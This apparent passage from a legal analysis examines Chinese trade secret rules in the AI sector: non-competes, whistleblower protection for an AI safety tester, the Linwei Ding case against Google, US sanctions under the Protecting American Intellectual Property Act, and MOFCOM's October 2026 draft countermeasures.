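This ruling is narrower than official campaigns against "malicious poaching" could make it sound. The court relied on the earlier settlement, the scale of the hiring and the scheme to get around non-competes. None of these factors is present when an AI lab simply offers a rival's engineer more money. The settlement is more troubling for employees because it could keep people from working at a major employer even though they had never signed a non-compete, received no compensation and had no say in the deal.

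Since 1 May 2026, companies that infringe again after a settlement have also faced a greater risk of punitive damages. DLA Piper notes that a revised Supreme People's Court interpretation treats such repeat infringement, or the use of shell companies to escape liability, as a sign of intent.

### Rewarding research and spreading know-how

The chip case shows why employers want strong protection. Huawei started its Wi-Fi chip project in 2011, and Zunpai raised several hundred million yuan within two years of its founding. If departing staff could freely take ten years of work to a new company, fewer firms would pay for long research projects. Those that did might split the work so that no engineer saw enough of it to be useful elsewhere, which would slow the research.

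But much technical knowledge spreads only when people change jobs. Chen Yifang, the chief judge of the Supreme People's Court division that handles labour disputes, told China Daily that free movement of workers puts resources to better use, promotes innovation and helps industries upgrade. In AI, secrecy about failures can be particularly wasteful. If five labs each spend RMB 10 million to learn that the same method does not work, the industry has spent RMB 50 million on one result.

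California offers some support for this view. It has refused to enforce most non-competes since the nineteenth century, and Silicon Valley developed there. The region also had strong universities, investors and defence contracts, so the comparison proves little by itself. But it does show that a technology industry can thrive without non-competes, though California companies can still sue over stolen secrets.

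A duty of confidentiality is the better tool where it works, because it restricts use of the secret but leaves the person free to take the job. Employers will keep wanting non-competes for researchers as long as secrets that employees carry in their memory are so hard to trace. Article 15 and the Supreme People's Court's limit both make it easier to change jobs, but they help most when a person's knowledge is ordinary. A leading AI researcher may be bound by a valid non-compete and, if Bloomberg's report on travel approvals is right, also need permission to go abroad.

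### Reporting a danger

Article 15 generally exempts people who lawfully disclose a trade secret to a state body, or to a statutory body with administrative functions, for purposes such as exposing illegal acts or protecting national security or the public interest. Suppose a safety tester at a Chinese AI lab finds that an unreleased model gives workable instructions for making a toxin, and the managers decide to release it anyway. Under this exemption, the tester could take the results to a Chinese regulator even if the release broke no law.

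SAMR's 2020 draft had a broader exemption, which covered disclosures necessary for environmental protection, public health or public safety, regardless of who received them. In that draft, SAMR also told companies to include immunity for whistleblowers and a ban on retaliation in their confidentiality agreements. By 2025 SAMR had restricted the exemption to disclosures to state bodies and dropped the contract clauses. The final exemption is slightly wider than the one in the 2025 draft, because it also covers disclosures to the statutory bodies and is no longer limited to employees, former employees and business partners.

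Article 15 prevents a finding of infringement but does not protect the tester's job, and the Provisions do not ban retaliation. A dismissed tester would have to rely on ordinary labour law, which provides for reinstatement or compensation after an unlawful dismissal. Article 16 requires market regulators to keep informants' identities confidential, but it concerns people who report trade secret theft, so a tester who reports a dangerous model cannot count on it.

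Going to the press or posting the results online is much riskier. Article 11 counts making a secret public as disclosure, and the whistleblower exemption does not mention journalists or the public. The tester could invoke Article 15's final category, which covers "other" acts that do not infringe, but that argument is weak because SAMR chose to narrow the whistleblower exemption. Publication can also destroy a secret's entire value, so the loss might easily pass the normal criminal threshold.

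The tester's better defence is that the warning contains no trade secret. A competitor could make little use of the fact that a model failed a safety test. Article 7 requires that the information itself can bring a business benefit. The lab might argue that the news would hurt its reputation, but hiding bad news is a different kind of advantage. The defence becomes weaker if the tester publishes the full test set, the model's weights or details of its training. A careful tester would describe the danger and leave those out, though the lab could still sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement that covers more than trade secrets.

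Reporting to a foreign regulator carries the most legal risk. The "state bodies" in Article 15 are most naturally read as Chinese ones. Illegally sending a trade secret abroad can bring a charge under Article 219-1 of the Criminal Law, which sets no minimum loss. That article could also apply to a leak to a foreign newspaper. China's Data Security Law forbids people in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval, whether or not the data is a trade secret. If the same model were on sale in Europe, the tester could not safely send the test files to a European regulator without that approval.

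## The dispute with the United States and the October 2026 draft

In 2026 the United States repeatedly accused Chinese companies of stealing American technology, and in October it imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities. A week later, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) proposed its own measures against foreigners who take Chinese trade secrets. The draft Special Provisions on Protecting Chinese Trade Secrets (保护中国商业秘密特别规定, "the October draft") resembles the American sanctions law more than it resembles SAMR's Provisions.

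### The accusations of April and September

In April the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, AFP reported. The two governments kept talking about AI, but by September the dispute had moved to allegations by American officials that Chinese AI companies had run industrial-scale campaigns to distill leading American models.

MOFCOM called these claims unfounded, according to MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026). It accused the United States of politicising a normal technical and commercial issue, applying double standards, and trying to monopolise computing power. It also threatened to retaliate if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

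The American complaint is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, and MOFCOM's answer does not address it. The complaint is hard to frame as trade secret theft because distillation through a paid account does not involve taking files. The October sanctions have a firmer basis because they follow a criminal case about copied documents.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, was a software engineer at Google. According to trial evidence reported in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the systems that connect thousands of them to train large models.

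While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded another company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, in 2023. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

American authorities arrested Ding in March 2024, and a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026. The judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US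 AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing the conviction.

The dismissal matters for the wider dispute because the remaining convictions support the claim that Ding stole from Google, but not that he did it for the Chinese state. Economic espionage under American law requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. To show this, prosecutors had cited Ding's presentations to investors, which stressed China's national AI policies, and his application to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government, which described his plans to help China reach internationally competitive computing power.

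Ding applied to the start-up programme of MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm, and cited his experience with Google's internal systems, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. The United States sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, two of MiraclePlus' funds and a partnership wholly owned by one of those funds.

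The Provisions would also cover much of this conduct, including the uploads to a private cloud account. If Zhisuan used the files in Shanghai, Google could in principle complain to the regulator there. MiraclePlus would be liable under Article 13 only if it knew or should have known that it was funding someone who was infringing a trade secret.

### How the American act works

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act became law on 5 January 2023. It directs the president to identify foreign persons who have knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of trade secrets belonging to Americans. The theft must have occurred on or after that date and must have contributed to, or be reasonably likely to cause, a significant threat to American national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability.

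The act also allows sanctions on people who never saw the stolen secrets, such as investors. It covers foreigners who gave significant support to the theft, companies that the thieves or supporters own or control, and the chief executives and directors of the companies involved.

The U.S. government can use the act without first obtaining a conviction or a court judgment. This makes it useful against people beyond the reach of American courts, where lawsuits and prosecutions are often ineffective, as the law firm Foley explains in *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*.

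The first sanctions under the act came on 24 February 2026, coincidentally the day SAMR issued the Provisions. They covered the Russian national Sergey Zelenyuk, his company Matrix, which does business as Operation Zero, and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes them as brokers of secrets stolen from an American company. The Justice, Treasury and State departments acted together. In *The Trump Administration Targets Trade Secret Theft Through First-of-Its-Kind Sanctions*, the law firm Steptoe took this as a sign of a broader approach.

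The act's start date limits the case against Ding's company, Zhisuan. Ding began copying files more than seven months before the act became law, and those early uploads do not count. The State Department's finding that Zhisuan engaged in or benefited from theft "on or after January 5, 2023" must rest on the later uploads, the December download and whatever Zhisuan gained from them.

For a company, the president must choose at least five sanctions from a list of 12. Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), which reproduces the Treasury's listing, shows the sanctions chosen for MiraclePlus' first fund. The United States blocks all the fund's property under US jurisdiction, bans transactions with the fund except imports of goods, and restricts loans to it from American banks. The loan restriction adds little to the transaction ban, but it counts toward the minimum of five.

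Americans also may not buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or bonds. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, issued a general licence the same day, according to its *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reports that the licence allows, until 19 January 2027, some transactions needed to wind down existing business.

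The sanctions probably hurt MiraclePlus more than Zhisuan, a young Shanghai company that may have no American assets or customers to lose. MiraclePlus invests in Chinese technology start-ups generally, so losing access to American money and partners could affect companies that have nothing to do with Google's files.

The president can waive sanctions in the national interest. They end if the president certifies to Congress that the person has stopped the conduct.

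### MOFCOM's reply

MOFCOM answered on 20 October, the day after the sanctions. It expressed "firm opposition" to them, calling them egregious and severely harmful to the legitimate rights of Chinese businesses. It said China's progress in AI came from long investment in basic research, independent innovation and open cooperation, and had "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets. It urged Washington to correct its mistake and warned that China would otherwise take "necessary measures", which it did not specify.

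MOFCOM is answering a broader charge than the one in the sanctions. The trial evidence about Ding's uploads is detailed, and China's investment in research does not contradict it. But the example of one engineer and a company founded in 2023 cannot establish that China's AI industry depends on theft, so MOFCOM has a reasonable point if American officials use the case to argue that it does.

### What the October draft would do

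According to MOFCOM's notice of 26 October, the draft is meant to safeguard China's sovereignty, security and development interests and to protect the lawful rights of Chinese rights holders. The ministry's department of treaties and law took comments until 24 November 2026.

The draft covers foreign entities that infringe Chinese trade secrets in international trade and related activities. The conduct must also harm China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or pose a real threat to them, Yin (2026) reported in the Global Times article *China seeks input on new rules to protect trade secrets*.

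Unlike Article 29 of the Provisions, the draft does not require any effect on competition inside China. It could therefore reach a Singapore company that uses the delivery company's method only in Indonesia, but MOFCOM would have to show that losing a way to predict restaurant orders threatens the nation, which would be hard. It would be much easier to show this for an advanced chip design or the weights of a leading AI model, though "development interests" is vague enough to cover a lot of ordinary industry.

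If a foreign entity meets the test, MOFCOM could take one or more of six measures, which the financial news outlet Yicai lists:

1. restrict or ban its trade with China in goods, technology and services, and ban exports of relevant items to it;
2. restrict or ban new investment by it in China;
3. restrict or ban the entry of its personnel and vehicles, ships or aircraft;
4. restrict or cancel its personnel's work permits and their right to stay or live in China;
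5. impose a fine according to the seriousness of the case;
6. take other necessary measures.

These measures would partly solve the problem that SAMR's regulators have with infringers abroad, because MOFCOM could stop a company's goods at the border and refuse its staff entry without first finding its property in China. This would seriously threaten a foreign carmaker that sells many cars in China, but a company with no Chinese business could ignore MOFCOM as easily as it could ignore a market regulator.

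Any company, organisation or individual could report an infringement or suggest that MOFCOM act, so the complainant would not have to own the secret. MOFCOM would then investigate whether the conduct harms national interests. Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, told Global Times that foreign companies engaged in normal and lawful business would not face restrictions. That assurance depends on who decides whether an infringement occurred. Yin's account of the procedure does not include a prior decision by a court or market regulator. Experts can also disagree about whether a technology is secret, as they did in the nano-alloy case.

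A foreign entity could apply to have the measures changed or cancelled once it has stopped the infringement, removed the danger and compensated for the losses. MOFCOM would assess the application and could keep the measures in place even if the owner of the secret had accepted a settlement and wanted to resume business. In special circumstances, a Chinese company could ask MOFCOM for permission to deal with a restricted entity. A factory that can get a vital part only from that entity would be a likely applicant.

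The draft therefore gives the state more control over a dispute than the Provisions do, but like the Provisions, it would not let the state block a transfer that the owner wants.

### The Foreign Trade Law behind the draft

MOFCOM cites the Foreign Trade Law as the draft's main basis. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress revised that law on 27 December 2025, and the revision took effect on 1 March 2026. The law's fifth chapter covers intellectual property, which includes trade secrets under Chinese law.

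Article 32 lets MOFCOM temporarily ban imports of an infringer's goods if imported goods infringe intellectual property and endanger the order of foreign trade. Article 34 lets it act against intellectual property owners whose abuse of their rights, such as forbidding a licensee to challenge a patent, endangers fair competition in foreign trade. Article 35 allows trade measures against a country that fails to give Chinese people and companies equal treatment or adequate protection for their intellectual property.

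The 2004 version of China's Foreign Trade Law already provided for import bans for infringement, as well as powers over abusive licences and countries with weak IP protection. China IP Law Update's *China’s National People’s Congress Releases Foreign Trade Law With IP Chapter* nonetheless describes the IP chapter as introducing trade sanctions for infringement. It also suggests that MOFCOM might become something like the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports made with stolen trade secrets.

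The chapter is also a poor fit for the October draft. Article 32 concerns imported goods, so it would not help against a foreign company that uses a stolen method to run an online service or sells only outside China. Article 35 concerns how a country protects intellectual property, rather than the conduct of a particular company, which is the draft's subject.

Article 40, in the next chapter, is a better basis. It allows MOFCOM to restrict a foreign person's trade with China if that person endangers China's sovereignty, security or development interests. MOFCOM can also do so if the person seriously harms Chinese people or companies, either by cutting off normal business with them in breach of market principles or by discriminating against them. Trade secret theft is not listed, and it falls under the first ground only if it also endangers national interests, which probably explains the draft's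 high threshold.

The sanctions in the draft are harder to trace to the statute. Article 40 lists restrictions on trade in goods, technology and services, "and other measures" (等措施), but does not mention investment, entry or residence permits. As a ministry, MOFCOM cannot create such powers for itself, so it would have to rely on the open wording of Article 40 or on other laws. The draft also provides for fines "in accordance with law" (依法), which suggests the amounts have to be set elsewhere.

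The Foreign Trade Law would give a MOFCOM trade ban considerable force inside China. Under Article 77, customs must refuse to clear the banned goods and banks to handle the payments. Article 76 penalises anyone who trades with the restricted person or helps by providing services such as freight, storage or an online platform. Unless another rule sets a different penalty, MOFCOM confiscates the illegal gains and, if these reach RMB 500,000, adds a fine of one to five times the amount. A Chinese importer that earned RMB 1 million from a banned supplier could therefore lose RMB 2 million to 6 million in all, and MOFCOM could bar it from the relevant trade for one to five years.

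MOFCOM had most of these powers before the October draft. Its Unreliable Entity List rules, in force since 2020, cover foreign companies, organisations and individuals that endanger the same three national interests. The rules let MOFCOM's working group act on outside reports and let Chinese companies apply for permission to deal with a listed entity. Their measures are almost the same as the draft's, including those on vehicles and residence permits. The draft's main addition is to name trade secret infringement as a reason for using these powers.

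### The Provisions, the October draft and the American act

| | Provisions | October draft | American act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect trade secrets and fair competition | Protect national interests and Chinese rights holders | Protect American security, foreign policy and the economy from trade secret theft |
| Whose secrets | Any owner's, Chinese or foreign | Chinese rights holders' | Americans' |
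| Target | Anyone who infringes | Foreign entities that infringe | Foreign thieves, beneficiaries and supporters, companies they control, and company leaders |
| Trigger | Infringement | Infringement that harms national interests or poses a real threat to them | Significant theft since 5 January 2023 that threatens national interests |
| Who decides | Local market regulators | MOFCOM | The president, through the State and Treasury departments |
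| Sanctions | Stop order, confiscation, fine of up to RMB 5 million | Limits on trade, investment, entry and residence; fines | At least five of 12, including blocked property and limits on loans and investment |
| Review | Administrative reconsideration or a lawsuit | Application to MOFCOM; reconsideration or a lawsuit under the Foreign Trade Law | Petition to the Treasury or a lawsuit in federal court |

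Huo Jianguo, a former head of MOFCOM's research academy, told Global Times that the draft differs from existing rules because it links trade secrets to sovereignty, security and development interests. He is mostly right. Under the Provisions, harm to national interests only increases a fine, while the draft allows penalties only if there is such harm or a real threat of it.

The draft and the American act have the same basic design. Each protects one country's secrets against foreigners, requires harm beyond the owner's loss, and gives the decision to the government. The American act probably covers more of the people involved, because it expressly includes financial supporters and company directors. It also freezes property, which the draft does not list, though MOFCOM might try to do so under "other necessary measures".

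Under the draft, a foreign entity that wants MOFCOM to lift the measures is expected to compensate the victim for its losses, while the American act requires only that the conduct stop. A Chinese company could use the threat of a trade ban to obtain a settlement, much as trade secret owners already obtain settlements while a market regulator is deciding on a fine.

Court review could be weak under the draft. Article 79 of the Foreign Trade Law lets a party to foreign trade sue over an official decision, but Chinese courts do not hear challenges to acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. A court might treat a MOFCOM finding about national sovereignty as an act of state.

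### Did the sanctions prompt the draft?

Global Times reported "no official indication" that the draft was a response to the American sanctions. Hu described the draft as part of a broader effort to strengthen China's law on foreign trade and investment. MOFCOM's notice does not mention the United States.

Chinese law was already moving in this direction. State Council Decree No. 801, in force since May 2025, gave the government rules for intellectual property disputes involving foreign countries. Zhong Lun's *China's Trade Policy Tools in IPR Protection Framework* treats the decree and the Foreign Trade Law as one set of policy tools. In September 2025, more than a year before the sanctions on Ding's company, MLex's *China's draft Foreign Trade Law sharpens sanctions response, aligns with global rules* reported that the planned revision of the Foreign Trade Law would strengthen intellectual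 property protection and China's means of countering foreign sanctions. MOFCOM published its draft technology export catalogue on 16 October, three days before the American announcement.

The timing still does not look like a coincidence. MOFCOM threatened retaliation in September and "necessary measures" on 20 October, and six days later it published a draft on the same subject as the sanctions. The draft also closely resembles the American act, which Chinese officials had been able to study since January 2023 and had seen Washington use in February 2026.

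Six days is a short time to write a new legal instrument and clear it for publication. Working that fast is less implausible here than usual, because MOFCOM could take the measures from its 2020 rules. But if MOFCOM had only wanted to retaliate quickly, it could already have used those rules to investigate an American company and announce restrictions without waiting four weeks for comments.

MOFCOM was probably preparing the draft before 19 October as part of its work under the new Foreign Trade Law, though the sanctions may have influenced when it published the draft. The American act could have shaped the text in either case. Internal drafts dated before the sanctions would be the best evidence, but MOFCOM has little reason to release them.
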